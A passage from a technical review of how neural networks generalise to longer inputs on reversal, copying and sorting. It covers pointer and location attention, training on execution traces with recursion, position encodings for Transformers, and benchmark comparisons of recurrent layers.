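In training, the controller learned to put the input token in the record, reverse a counter's direction at the first blank, and output the token that the lookup returned. It learned this from inputs and answers alone, without examples of the right counter movements. The three machines trained on lengths up to 40 learned different arrangements of their counters, but in each, a counter moved forward during reading and back during writing.

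The million-token result is therefore strong evidence that gradient descent can find a small general rule when the memory makes that rule easy to express. It is much weaker evidence about LSTMs, which must also learn how to store tokens. Like the model behind that result, the Stack-RNN has built-in memory operations (push and pop) and learns when to use them.

### Pointers and attention by location

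A network with attention has enough storage for reversal but no built-in way to move back one position at each step. A pointer, which is a stored address that the network can follow or change, provides this.

Pointer-Augmented Neural Memory (PANM), which Hung Le and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses explicit memory addresses. The network learns to assign addresses, follow them and do arithmetic with them, separately from the contents stored there. To reverse a string, it would start at the address of the last token and subtract 1 at each step. A long string still produces addresses that never occurred in training, but subtracting 1 remains the same operation.

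Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023), in *Monotonic Location Attention for Length Generalization*, built movement into the attention of a GRU encoder-decoder. They trained networks on 10,000 strings of 5 to 10 digits and tested them on 2,000 strings at each of three longer lengths. The table gives full-sequence accuracy, the median of five runs, and the networks had to produce the end symbol themselves:

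| Attention | Copying, lengths 15 / 30 / 100 | Reversal, lengths 15 / 30 / 100 |
|---|---|---|
| By content | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Relative | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Earlier location attention | 99.8% / 0% / 0% | 0.7% / 0% / 0% |
| Relative, with optional flip | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| OneStep | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Monotonic | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

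Attention by content is the ordinary kind discussed earlier. Relative attention adds a score for the distance between the input position $i$ and the output step $t$. In copying, the right distance is always zero. In reversing a string of $n$ tokens it is

$$i - t = n + 1 - 2t$$

which for four tokens gives 3, 1, −1 and −3. The distance changes at every step and depends on the length, so no fixed preference for one distance can work.

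The solution is to offer the decoder the stored states in reverse order as well. If $e_i$ is the state at position $i$, the network forms

$$e_i^{\text{dir}} = \alpha\, e_i + (1-\alpha)\, e_{n+1-i}$$

and learns to set $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, from a summary of the whole input. With $\alpha$ near 0, the last token comes first, and reversing the string becomes the same task as copying it. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea point out that the network chooses the direction itself. For reversal, however, the flip does most of the work that the task requires, and the network has only to learn to switch it on.

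OneStep attention keeps the flip but replaces the fixed distance with a movable focus. Its position at step $t$ is

$$\mu_t = p_{t-1} + \frac{m_t}{n-1}$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is the average position that the decoder attended to at the previous step and $m_t$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The network scales all positions to run from 0 to 1, so a full step to the next token is $1/(n-1)$ at any length $n$. A bell-shaped curve around $\mu_t$ determines how much attention each token gets. The decoder can thus learn to stay where it is or to move on by one token, and both operations work the same way on long strings.

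The earlier location attention, by Dubois and colleagues (2020), could in theory begin at the end of a string and step backwards without a flip, but it failed in practice. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea attribute this to its larger number of learned choices, which lets errors accumulate. Their ablations partly support this explanation. When they restored the old, freer way of choosing a reference position to OneStep attention, reversal accuracy was 98.6% at length 30 but zero at length 100. Restoring the old function for the size of each step, which rounds it towards a whole number, reduced reversal accuracy to zero even at length 15. With no such function, reversal was perfect at all three lengths, so the rounding function did more harm than the freedom to take larger steps.

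These scores are for whole answers, so 100% at ten times the longest training length is a strong result. However, the development set contained strings of 10 to 15 digits. If Ray Chowdhury and Caragea used it to choose settings or decide when to stop training, they may have favoured networks that already handled strings somewhat longer than those in training.

Each restriction on movement also rules out some tasks. In one task, the input repeats each digit a fixed number of times and the network must write it only once, so that 4, 4, 4 followed by five 7s becomes 4, 7. This requires the focus to jump several positions at once. OneStep attention solved 0.1% of these inputs at length 15. Monotonic attention, which allows larger steps but only in one direction, solved all of them at that length and 98.8% at length 100. However, when the task was to apply a series of lookup tables from right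 to left, monotonic attention solved only 28.5% of inputs one token longer than those in training and none of the longer ones, while OneStep attention solved all of these inputs.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea did not test sorting, and a focus that moves in one direction does not suit it. To sort 8, 29, 2, 11, the decoder would have to look at positions 3, 1, 4 and 2, in that order. The next position depends on the values of the tokens, so the decoder would have to compare or count them to find it.

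## Training networks on the steps of a sorting algorithm

To sort with a pointer, a network has to compare tokens and use the result to choose where to move the pointer next. Researchers can train it on sorted answers alone, so that it has to learn a procedure itself, or they can show it a procedure by training it on execution traces. An execution trace lists the actions that an algorithm takes on one input, and the network learns to predict the next action. Networks trained on traces have sorted arrays far longer than any in their training data, and researchers have proved that a few of these networks work at every length.

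### A bubble sort as an execution trace

Bubble sort sweeps through a list from left to right, compares each number with its right-hand neighbour, and swaps the two if the left one is larger. For the list 8, 29, 2, 11, the first two sweeps look like this:

| Sweep | Numbers compared | Action | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 29 | none | 8, 29, 2, 11 |
| 1 | 29 and 2 | swap | 8, 2, 29, 11 |
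| 1 | 29 and 11 | swap | 8, 2, 11, 29 |
| 2 | 8 and 2 | swap | 2, 8, 11, 29 |
| 2 | 8 and 11 | none | 2, 8, 11, 29 |
| 2 | 11 and 29 | none | 2, 8, 11, 29 |

Two more sweeps follow without any swaps, because this version makes as many sweeps as there are numbers.

A network trained on the steps of a sorting algorithm gets a correction at every step, while one trained only on answers gets just the unsorted and sorted lists and has to learn its own method, such as counting. In step-by-step training, the right action depends on two neighbouring numbers, whatever the length of the list, and the error signal doesn't have to pass back through hundreds of other steps. *Debugging code world models* (2026), which examines language models that predict the effect of each operation in a program, describes such training as "a sequence of locally supervised updates".

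The list usually stays outside the network, which reads only the numbers under its pointers. The network therefore doesn't need enough memory to store the whole input.

### The Neural Programmer-Interpreter

In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas trained an LSTM on traces divided into subprograms. The program BUBBLESORT calls BUBBLE for each sweep and RESET to move the pointers back to the start. BUBBLE calls BSTEP for each pair of neighbours, and BSTEP calls other subprograms that compare the pair, swap it if necessary and move the pointers. The full trace has 116 calls for the four numbers above and about 3,200 for 20 numbers.

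Every program has its own learned vector, but they all share one LSTM:

$$h_t = f_{\text{lstm}}(s_t, p_t, h_{t-1})$$

Here $p_t$ is the vector of the current program, and $s_t$ encodes the numbers under the pointers and any arguments the program has received. The network uses $h_t$ to predict whether the current program should end, which program to call next and what arguments to pass. When one program calls another, the system saves the LSTM's state on a stack, starts the new program with a state of zeros, and restores the saved state when the new program ends.

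Reed and de Freitas trained the system on 1,216 traces of sorting single-digit numbers, 64 for each array length from 2 to 20. It could sort arrays of up to about 60 numbers. On longer arrays, its pointers moved the wrong number of steps, which suggests that it had trouble counting. A plain encoder-decoder LSTM with the same number of layers and units, also trained on 1,216 examples, failed beyond length 25. When all arrays had 20 numbers, the trace-trained system sorted almost perfectly after 8 examples, while the plain LSTM needed more than 250.

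Comparing the number of examples exaggerates the gap, because eight traces of length 20 contain roughly 26,000 labelled calls, whereas 250 sorted answers contain only 5,000 labelled numbers. The plain LSTM also had far less data than the networks in the counting experiments, which trained on hundreds of thousands or millions of strings, so its failure beyond length 25 is weak evidence about LSTMs in general. The trace-trained system also had an external array and pointers, so it is unclear from the comparison whether these or the traces made the difference.

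Reed and de Freitas also compared networks trained with and without traces on adding numbers. Without traces, a plain LSTM worked up to just over 2,000 digits when it received the digits of both numbers in aligned pairs, starting with the last, and wrote each digit of the sum immediately. An LSTM that had to read both numbers before answering barely got past five digits. The trace-trained system was correct at every length they tried, up to 3,000 digits, after training on at most 20. Much of the benefit of traces therefore seems to come from making each decision depend on nearby information. For addition, a suitable arrangement of the digits can achieve this without a trace. Sorting has no such arrangement, because the last number in the input may be the first in the output.

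### Recursion removes the need to count

During a sweep, BUBBLE calls BSTEP once for every pair, and BUBBLE's LSTM state carries over from one call to the next. The network can therefore learn to stop after a certain number of calls instead of at the end of the array. Cai, Shin and Song (2017) prevented this in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* by changing the traces so that programs call themselves. After comparing one pair and moving the pointers, BSTEP calls itself to process the rest of the array. The new call starts with a state of zeros, which contains no information about how many pairs came before.

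Cai and colleagues trained networks on 100 bubble sort traces from arrays of at most two numbers, then tested them on 30 random arrays per length. Without recursion, the network sorted every array of two numbers but only 6.7% of those with three. With recursion, it sorted all test arrays, including those with 90 numbers.

The traces show why the difference is so large. An array of two numbers needs one comparison per sweep, so no sweep in the ordinary trace continues to a second pair. In the recursive trace, BSTEP compares the only pair and calls itself, and the new call ends at once because the pointers have reached the end. On a longer array, the new call finds another pair and is in the same kind of situation as the first call, which the network has already learned to handle. All the repeated parts have to be recursive for this to work. When Cai and colleagues made only BUBBLESORT call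 itself, accuracy was 23% at length 3 and zero at length 8.

"Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion" also reports results for quicksort, which picks one number, moves smaller numbers to its left and larger ones to its right, and then sorts each side in the same way. A network trained on a non-recursive version of the algorithm was 100% accurate up to length 7, but its accuracy fell to 73.3% at length 11 and 30% at length 20.

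These results seem to conflict with those of Reed and de Freitas, whose system sorted about 60 numbers without recursion. The training sets account for most of the difference:

| Experiment | Training traces | Longest training array | Without recursion | With recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, Reed and de Freitas | 1,216 | 20 | works up to about 60 | not tested |
| Bubble sort, Cai and colleagues | 100 | 2 | 100% at 2, 6.7% at 3, 0% at 8 | 100% up to 90 |
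| Bubble sort variant, Cai and colleagues | 3 | 7 | 86.7% at 7, 6.7% at 8, 0% at 9 | 100% up to 70 |
| Quicksort, Cai and colleagues | 4 | 5 | 100% at 7, 73.3% at 11, 0% at 70 | 100% up to 70 |

In the bubble sort variant, the network receives information only about which of the two numbers is larger. Its performance drops sharply between lengths 7 and 8, just past the longest training array. Reed and de Freitas used far more traces and covered every length from 2 to 20, so their network had many more chances to learn when a sweep should end. Cai and colleagues also had to write their own version of the system because there was no public code, which may have made some difference.

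Cai and colleagues trained a non-recursive network to add numbers of at most three digits, and it then correctly added numbers of up to 5,000 digits. Their claim that recursion is essential for neural programs to generalise is therefore too strong.

### Why recursion allows a proof

No test on finitely many lengths can show that an ordinary LSTM will sort every array. In the non-recursive bubble sort, each additional number makes the LSTM run for more steps within a sweep, so it receives an input sequence that no shorter array could produce.

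Recursion puts a limit on these sequences. Every call starts from the same state of zeros, lasts for only a few steps and receives inputs from a small set, such as which number is larger and whether a pointer has reached the end. There are therefore only finitely many sequences of inputs that can occur within a call. If $V$ is the set of these sequences, $M$ the network and $P$ the correct program, it is enough to check that

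$$M(i) = P(i) \quad \text{for every } i \in V$$

If the network takes the right next step in every such case, each call does its part correctly and passes a smaller problem to the next, so an array of any length ends up sorted. He and Wu's guarantee for learners with finitely many situations works in a similar way. An LSTM has far too many states to check them all, but resetting the state makes the check practical.

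Cai and colleagues worked out $V$ for each task and looked for inputs that would produce every sequence in it. For quicksort, the single array 8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7 was enough. One array of ten numbers was also enough for the bubble sort variant, while addition needed 20,181 problems. The trained networks passed all these tests. The proof doesn't cover the original bubble sort, which reads the digits themselves and has a much larger $V$.

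The proof depends on $V$ being complete, which Cai and colleagues established partly by reasoning about the algorithm by hand. They also assumed that the array, the pointers and the stack of saved states work at any size. An earlier version of their quicksort generalised just as well in tests, but its extra functions made it too hard to work out which cases they had to check.

### When networks ignore the steps

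Training a network on an algorithm's steps does not guarantee that it will follow them. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained a standard model from CLRS, a benchmark for training networks on algorithms, to predict both the intermediate states of insertion sort and the final order. Its error on the final order fell quickly during training, but its error on the intermediate states stayed high. On arrays of 16 numbers, they tried to read a final answer from the model's internal state after each step. After four steps, the answer was already correct for 32 of 64 arrays, although insertion sort finished none of them before step 14. The model had apparently found a shortcut. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter can't take such a shortcut, because it can change the array only through the actions it learned from the traces.

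Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a model that has to work step by step. Insertion sort takes the next number and swaps it leftwards until the number to its left is no larger. In their model, the numbers sit in a chain, and each has a four-bit label for its role, such as "the number being inserted". At each step, the network outputs which neighbours to swap and the next label for each number. It rounds each label bit to 0 or 1 before the next step, so it cannot accumulate other information about how long it has been running.

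After training only on arrays of 16 numbers, this model sorted all test arrays of 16, 64 and 128 numbers. The number next in line may be far from the pair that the network is comparing, so an extra node collects information from the whole chain and passes it to every position. During training, this node also had to predict whether the current insertion was finished. Without that objective, the model sorted no arrays correctly, even at length 16, although it still received the correct labels and values at every step.

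The model is recurrent in depth, meaning that it applies the same weights to the whole array at each step of the algorithm. Its storage grows with the array, whereas an LSTM reads the numbers one by one into a fixed-size state, so the model's results are not evidence about how well LSTMs can store or sort a sequence. There is no proof that the model works beyond length 128. The extra node spreads its attention over 30 connections at length 16 and 254 at length 128, so the model still operates under different conditions as arrays get longer.

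Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, found that the information a network receives at each step can affect whether it generalises. They trained two networks to imitate sorting algorithms on lists of 10 to 20 numbers. One received the comparisons between all pairs and chose which two numbers to swap. It sorted every test list of 10 and 20 numbers, but only 72% of lists of five and none of the lists of 40. The other had four pointers and received comparisons only between the numbers at the pointers and next to them. It sorted every test list, including those of 1,000 numbers. The networks also differed in the actions they could take, so the result may not be due to information alone. *Neural Execution Engines* (2020) reports a similar pattern in Transformers, which generalised when they learned an algorithm's small subroutines but not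 when they learned to sort directly.

### State-space models and LSTMs with tools

More recent work applies the same approach to state-space models that can call an external program, known as a tool. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) prove that a model with fixed memory must eventually fail on any task where the number of possible answers keeps growing, such as sorting. They prove this by counting states, as in the earlier section on memory. The limit still holds if the model writes out its reasoning or calls a tool once before it answers.

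Repeated calls to an external memory remove this limitation. Malach and colleagues prove that, for any computable task, a simple learner trained on suitable traces can generalise to all lengths with an arbitrarily small error rate. The traces show a Turing machine reading and writing one symbol at a time. The machine has a fixed set of rules, so examples of moderate length will contain nearly all the rules that matter. However, the learner in the proof only looks up what happened in the training traces, so the proof does not guarantee that gradient descent will succeed.

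In the experiments, gradient descent often did. The memory tool had pointers that the model could move by one token, and the training traces followed the usual written methods of arithmetic. After training on numbers of up to five digits, both an LSTM and the state-space model Mamba added numbers of 1,000 digits without error. The table shows the largest problems on which each network scored above 5% in other tasks, with its accuracy there:

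| Task | Largest in training | Mamba | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 (100%) | 500 (100%) | 500 (100%) |
| Multiplying by a two-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 100 (100%) |
| Evaluating a network of logical formulas | 10 nodes | 1,000 (98%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 8 disks | 12 (49%) | 8 (100%) | 8 (100%) |

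These results are the best of two training runs, or of up to ten for the Tower of Hanoi. Solving that puzzle with 12 disks takes more than 385,000 tokens, and a single wrong token counts as failure, so even with a token accuracy of at least 99.75%, Mamba did not solve it reliably.

The addition procedure that Malach and colleagues tested includes a reversal, although they did not test sorting. The model writes the digits of the sum from right to left, along with the carries, and then moves a pointer back through them to write the answer in the normal order. They counted a run as correct only if every step matched the trace, which means their LSTM read back about 1,000 digits in reverse without error, although it had trained on sums of numbers with at most five digits. It only had to keep moving the pointer until it reached a marker, without storing or counting the digits.

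In further tests on addition, Mamba needed the tool and the traces together. When the model had to give the answer directly, or could call a calculator only once, it was perfect at five digits but hardly generalised to longer numbers. When it trained on the full traces but had to predict what the memory would return, it did poorly even on short numbers, so the traces were of little use when the model couldn't reliably retrieve what they referred to.

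### Can a network find the algorithm itself?

In all the successful experiments with traces, the designers knew the algorithm before training and chose the subprograms, the pointers and the information available at each step. In the neural insertion sort, they also supplied the result of every comparison. The results therefore show that a network can faithfully carry out a known procedure on inputs much longer than those used in training. Finding the procedure is a different problem, and two studies show how much of it a network can solve.

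Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, removed the traces from the Neural Programmer-Interpreter. Their system learned by trial and error, using a search that tries out possible actions in advance. It still received a list of subprograms, an order specifying which ones could call which, and a test of whether each had done its job. They trained one version on lists of two to seven numbers and a recursive version on two to four:

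| Version | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 60 | Length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with search | 100% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| Ordinary, network alone | 85% | 85% | 40% | 10% |
| Recursive, with search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recursive, network alone | 70% | 60% | 35% | 10% |

The recursive version sorted every list when it used search, which could try actions and check their results during testing as well as training. Without search, the recursive network was no better than the ordinary one. Recursion limits the number of situations a network has to handle, but the network must still choose correctly in each. The supplied hierarchy mattered even more. When the system of Pierrot and colleagues was trained without it on lists of up to four numbers, it sorted only 42% of lists of four and 1% of lists of six, even with search.

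Li and colleagues got better results with reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for results instead of showing it the right actions. They penalised every step, so that faster sorting earned a higher reward. A network that also had quicksort as a teacher sorted 1,000 numbers in an average of 25,635 steps, compared with 27,633 for quicksort, which imitation alone could at best have matched. The network had trained on lists of 30 to 50 numbers, and it sorted every test list of up to 10,000.

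Without a teacher, their network still learned to sort every test list of up to 1,000 numbers, though it needed an additional reward for swaps that brought the list closer to sorted order. It had the same instructions available as the network that learned from quicksort, but it did not discover the idea of dividing the list into parts. It took about 502,000 steps to sort 1,000 numbers, almost the same as insertion sort.

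The networks of Li and colleagues have no recurrent state. Each action depends only on the current comparisons and a small amount of information stored outside the network, such as which function is running. Li and colleagues credit this design with preventing errors from building up over millions of steps.

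## Transformers, newer recurrent models and the general question

Transformers show that removing the recurrent state, as Li and colleagues did, is not enough to make a network work on long inputs. A Transformer has no such state. It stores a vector for every token and updates all the vectors together in a fixed number of layers, each of which uses attention to mix information between tokens. Its memory grows with the input, and it does not have to preserve information about a token through hundreds of updates. Yet when Delétang and colleagues tested Transformers alongside recurrent networks in 2022, the best Transformer scored only 62.3% on reversal and 91.9% on sorting at lengths 41 to 500.

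The Transformer's reversal score of 62.3% is almost the same as the simple RNN's 62.0%, and a network that recalled 45 tokens of each string and guessed the rest would also get 62.3%. On sorting, the Transformer did far better than the simple RNN but only about two points better than a program that counts nothing except the length of the input, while the best LSTM scored 99.3%. One possible reason is that attention computes averages, which give each token's share of the input rather than its count. One more 0 changes that share by a fortieth in a string of 40 tokens and by a five-hundredth in a string of 500, so exact counts become harder to recover as strings get longer.

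### Positions that never occurred in training

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) marks the order of the tokens by splitting each vector into pairs of numbers and rotating them. From one position to the next, pair $j$ turns by the angle

$$\theta_j = 10000^{-2j/d}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector. Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, trace failures on long inputs to the slowest pairs. In training sequences of $L$ tokens, any pair with $\theta_j < 2\pi/L$ never completes a full turn, so a longer sequence rotates it to angles that never occurred in training. Reading and reversing 40 tokens takes 80 positions, and at that length nearly three quarters of the pairs are slow in this sense.

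One remedy, HoPE, stops rotating the slow pairs. Lévy and colleagues instead rotate them by a learned coordinate that depends on the token and its context and always stays within the trained range. They trained language models with a billion parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens and measured perplexity at positions 8,000 to 16,000. Perplexity stayed near 19 with either method but rose above 450 with ordinary RoPE, even in a version with slower rotations. However, as with the state-space models of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, low perplexity on long texts doesn't show that a model can recall every token.

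Lévy and colleagues also trained small Transformers on the tasks of Delétang and colleagues, including reversal and sorting of strings over ten symbols, with sequences of 256 tokens. At that length, the best position encoding for this group of tasks was PoPE, which separates a token's content from its position. It did worse on tasks that require looking up a particular token, and its perplexity on long texts rose to 42.9. On three tasks that involve arithmetic with remainders, four-layer Transformers stayed at chance with every encoding, so a better position encoding is not enough for every task.

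In 2023, Ruoss and colleagues proposed a different remedy called randomised positions. During training, the tokens receive increasing position numbers drawn at random from a range much larger than the training length, such as 3, 17 and 58 for a string of three. Training therefore already includes the large position numbers that a long test string needs. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, tested randomised positions with RoPE on 21 finite-state tasks, training on lengths 1 to 40 and testing on 41 to 500. They compared it with ALiBi, an encoding that lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens grows.

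Randomised positions raised accuracy from 61.1% to 91.5% on even pairs, a task that amounts to checking whether the first and last tokens of a binary string are equal. But on an arithmetic task they lowered accuracy from 54.4% to 31.4%, and a Transformer with no position signal scored higher than either, at 76.0%. On parity, where the answer depends on every token, the Transformer stayed at chance with both encodings. It averaged 100% on one of the 21 tasks with randomised positions and on four with ALiBi.

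### The short-program conjecture

Transformers generalise to new lengths on some tasks and not on others, and position encodings alone cannot explain the difference. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) conjectures that it depends on which programs a Transformer can express easily. The paper represents these programs in a version of RASP that restricts arithmetic on position numbers. RASP is a small language whose basic operations match what attention layers do, such as selecting all tokens that meet a condition and combining them. Under the conjecture, Transformers tend to generalise if a short program in the restricted language solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only on the trained lengths.

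Sorting is one of their examples. If all the numbers are different, a Transformer can produce each number of the answer with the same rule:

1. Select the input numbers that are larger than the last number written.
2. Write the smallest of them.

The rule doesn't depend on the length of the list or on any position. Reversal has a similar rule if all tokens are different: the network finds its last output token in the input and writes the token that precedes it there. This fails on binary strings, because the last output token occurs at about half of all input positions.

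The alternative is to look up tokens by distance. If the answer follows the input after a separator, then when the network writes answer token $k$, the token it needs is $2k-1$ places back. The distances are therefore 1, 3, 5 and so on, like the delays in a recurrent network. Training on strings of up to 40 tokens covers distances up to 79. A Transformer that had learned each distance separately could write the first 40 tokens of a longer answer but would have to guess the rest, for an average accuracy of about 61%. Delétang and colleagues' Transformer scored close to that, at 62.3%, although the average alone is not enough to confirm that it worked this way.

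In 2024, Huang and colleagues formalised the conjecture and proved that, under an idealised training procedure, Transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks expressible in C-RASP, a related language that includes counting operations. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, point out that copying strings with repeated parts is provably difficult in this language. The theory agrees with experiments in which Transformers trained on short strings often failed to copy longer ones that contained repetitions.

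A task without a short program may have one if the network writes down intermediate steps. Also in 2024, Hou and colleagues trained Transformers to write out their work as the successive tapes of a Turing machine. Each step copies the previous tape with a small change near the machine's head. These Transformers generalised to longer inputs when adding, multiplying and simulating randomly generated machines. Hou and colleagues proved that a short RASP program can simulate any Turing machine in this format, so in principle the method also covers reversal and sorting, although every step depends on copying text exactly.

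### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

Training may not find a short program even when one exists. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers with two attention layers and no position encoding to sort lists of exactly 16 different integers. Each network trained on about 246 million lists and sorted new lists of 16 perfectly. When the researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained network, some networks still sorted every list, while the others got almost none right.

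The networks that relied on both layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly, even though they had trained on lists of a single length. Those that used only the first layer failed on longer lists. The two groups differed only in their random initial weights and shared the same architecture, task and order of training data.

The difference comes from numbers that lie close together. A network that used only one layer could not sort a list of consecutive integers, such as 41 to 56 in random order, even at a short length. Such lists practically never occur in training. If a list contains $K$ different numbers drawn at random from 1 to $N$, the expected share of neighbours in the sorted list that differ by exactly 1 is

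$$\frac{K}{N}$$

With $N = 256$, this is about 6% for lists of 16 numbers, 50% for 128 and 100% for 256. The weakness therefore hardly matters in training, but it affects half of all steps at eight times the training length.

In the networks that generalise, the first of the two layers handles most of the small gaps and the second handles large ones. For gaps in between, Gatmiry and colleagues find evidence that the first layer gives the second an upper limit for the next number, so the second only searches a narrow range. The first layer also stays more selective on long lists. At eight times the training length, it gave noticeable attention to 3.1 tokens on average, compared with 8.7 in the networks that used one layer.

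Small changes to the scale of the initial weights could determine whether a network learned the method that generalises. When both layers started at the same scale, 26 of 100 networks learned it. All 100 did when the second layer's initial weights were 30% larger, and none did when the first layer's were 20% larger.

On the simpler task of finding the smallest number in a list, however, networks that used only one layer generalised better, because those that used both layers made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is common in long lists. The results on the two tasks suggest that a rule fails on longer inputs when the cases it handles badly, which are rare in the training data, become frequent. In the failure described by He and Wu's theorem, by contrast, the longer inputs contain something that no training input did.

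No list in the sorting experiments contained the same number twice. When numbers repeat, as in the sorting task of Delétang and colleagues, the network also has to track how many copies of each number to write, which a single attention layer without position encodings cannot do. The split between the networks also shows how much a result can depend on which runs count. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) trains five networks for each of 27 combinations of model size and position encoding and scores each combination by the greatest length that any of the five handles, so a task can count as solved even if most networks fail at it.

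### Copying and sorting in language models

Most large language models are Transformers, and their training texts contain many examples of copying. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings built from two symbols and ranging from 128 to about 4,000 tokens, far fewer than these models can read at once. All three failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%. The strings were deliberately repetitive, and in a separate experiment with 1,000-token strings, accuracy fell as repetition increased.

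Wen and colleagues suggest that the models mix two methods. One finds where the last few tokens occurred earlier and writes the token that followed them, which fails when those tokens occur in several places. The other locates the token by position, so the model must look back a distance that depends on the length of the string. They prove that a one-layer Transformer with any position encoding based on relative distance cannot do this for every binary string, even when the strings have at most five tokens. Two layers are enough, so the failure of larger models must come from the solutions that training tends to produce.

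Their own encoding gives every token a row and a column, with a new row after each line break. If the copy starts on a new line, each of its tokens has the same column as the matching token in the original, whatever the length. After training on strings of up to 100 tokens, one-layer models with this encoding copied perfectly at up to a thousand times that length, and 12-layer models at up to a hundred times. Reversal would not benefit in the same way, because the column to copy from moves one place left at each step while the output moves right. Reversal would need columns numbered from the end, much like the optional flip that Ray Chowdhury and Caragea gave their decoder.

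Reversal also starts at the end of the input, where language models are particularly weak. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that they struggle to locate the last few items in a list. Poor counting is not the cause, since the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model always counted the items correctly in lists of up to 20.

Sorting also gets harder with length, at least for a small model. *SEPO* (2026), which improves prompts automatically, tested Llama-3.1-8B on sorting lists of words. With the improved prompt, the model sorted 79% of lists of up to five words, 40% of those with 11 to 15, and 31% of those with 16 or more. Each figure comes from only 20 to 26 lists, and the model dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. The improved prompt corrected two kinds of error, wrong formatting and made-up words, but accuracy fell with length under every version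 of the prompt.

### Newer recurrent layers at a fixed length

The newer recurrent models replace the gates of an LSTM with updates that are linear in the previous state, which makes them faster to train. Many store a matrix instead of a vector. DeltaNet, for example, computes from each token a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and stores the value under the key:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \hat{v}_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

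Here $\hat{v}_t = S_{t-1}k_t$ is the value that the matrix $S$ already held under that key. The update, known as the delta rule, replaces this value with the new one, and $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of it is replaced. State-space models such as Mamba use a simpler, diagonal update, which only scales each stored number before adding new input.

*Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 architectures on 16 small tasks. Most of the models had 150,000 to 200,000 parameters. In the reversal task, a model reads 128 tokens and writes them in reverse order. It reads the correct previous token at each step of the answer, so an early mistake cannot cause later ones, but an answer with any wrong token counts as wrong. All training and test inputs have the same length, so the comparison tests learning and memory, not length generalisation.

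Standard Transformers and several delta-rule layers did best on the group of tasks that includes reversal and copying. State-space models, LSTMs and GRUs did worse. Jelassi and colleagues also found that state-space models did worse than Transformers on copying.

The size of the state can explain only some of this ranking. From the published settings, one can work out roughly how many numbers each model stores:

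| Model | Layers | State per layer | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 4 | 64 | 256 |
| LSTM | 4 | 64, plus a cell of 64 | 512 |
| DeltaNet | 2 | two matrices of 32 × 32 | 4,096 |
| Mamba | 4 | 128 × 16 | 8,192 |
| Transformer | 2 | grows with the input | no fixed limit |

Mamba stores twice as many numbers as DeltaNet, so the better results of the delta-rule layers must come from how they write and retrieve information. The LSTM has an eighth of DeltaNet's storage. Reversing 128 tokens from a vocabulary of nearly 300 requires storing about 1,000 bits, or two usable bits for every number in the LSTM's state. Its poor result may therefore reflect its small size more than a limitation of LSTMs in general, since Morita's larger LSTM, with a position signal, recalled most of 64 integers from much larger vocabularies.

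The sorting task in *Tasklets* is harder than sorting by value. The input contains 128 tokens of ten kinds, and the model has to list the kinds from most to least frequent. This was difficult for almost every architecture, and more difficult than reporting the counts. Sorting by frequency requires a network to compare large counts, the operation that Weiss and colleagues consider unreliable in an LSTM.

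The ranking was reversed on two other tasks, keeping a running sum modulo 10 and combining a series of rearrangements of five objects. LSTMs and GRUs did much better than Transformers and both families of linear recurrent layers, which got almost no inputs fully right even though the tasks need only 10 and 60 states, respectively.

### Finite-state tasks at lengths up to 500

Pert and colleagues tested the same strength of gated networks at lengths beyond training. Their experiment used the lengths of Delétang and colleagues, with three seeds for each network. The comparison included Gated DeltaNet, which adds a forget gate to the update above, and a new network of their own. The table gives average accuracy at lengths 41 to 500:

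| Task | Simple RNN | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet | Log-depth network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 53.4% | 100% |
| First and last token equal (even pairs) | 77.4% | 100% | 52.2% | 100% |
| Position after moves on a cycle of five | 100% | 60.3% | 25.8% | 100% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 100% | 100% | 76.5% | 100% |
| Brackets up to 12 deep | 92.7% | 82.1% | 74.6% | 96.0% |
| Recalling how a string began, four symbols | 85.0% | 97.3% | 69.4% | 100% |
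| Tasks with an average of 100%, out of 21 | 10 | 15 | 2 | 18 |

Parity shows why a linear update can be a handicap. At every 1 the network has to switch between two states, which a linear update could do by multiplying a stored number by −1. If the key has length 1, Gated DeltaNet multiplies what it holds under that key by

$$\alpha_t(1 - \beta_t)$$

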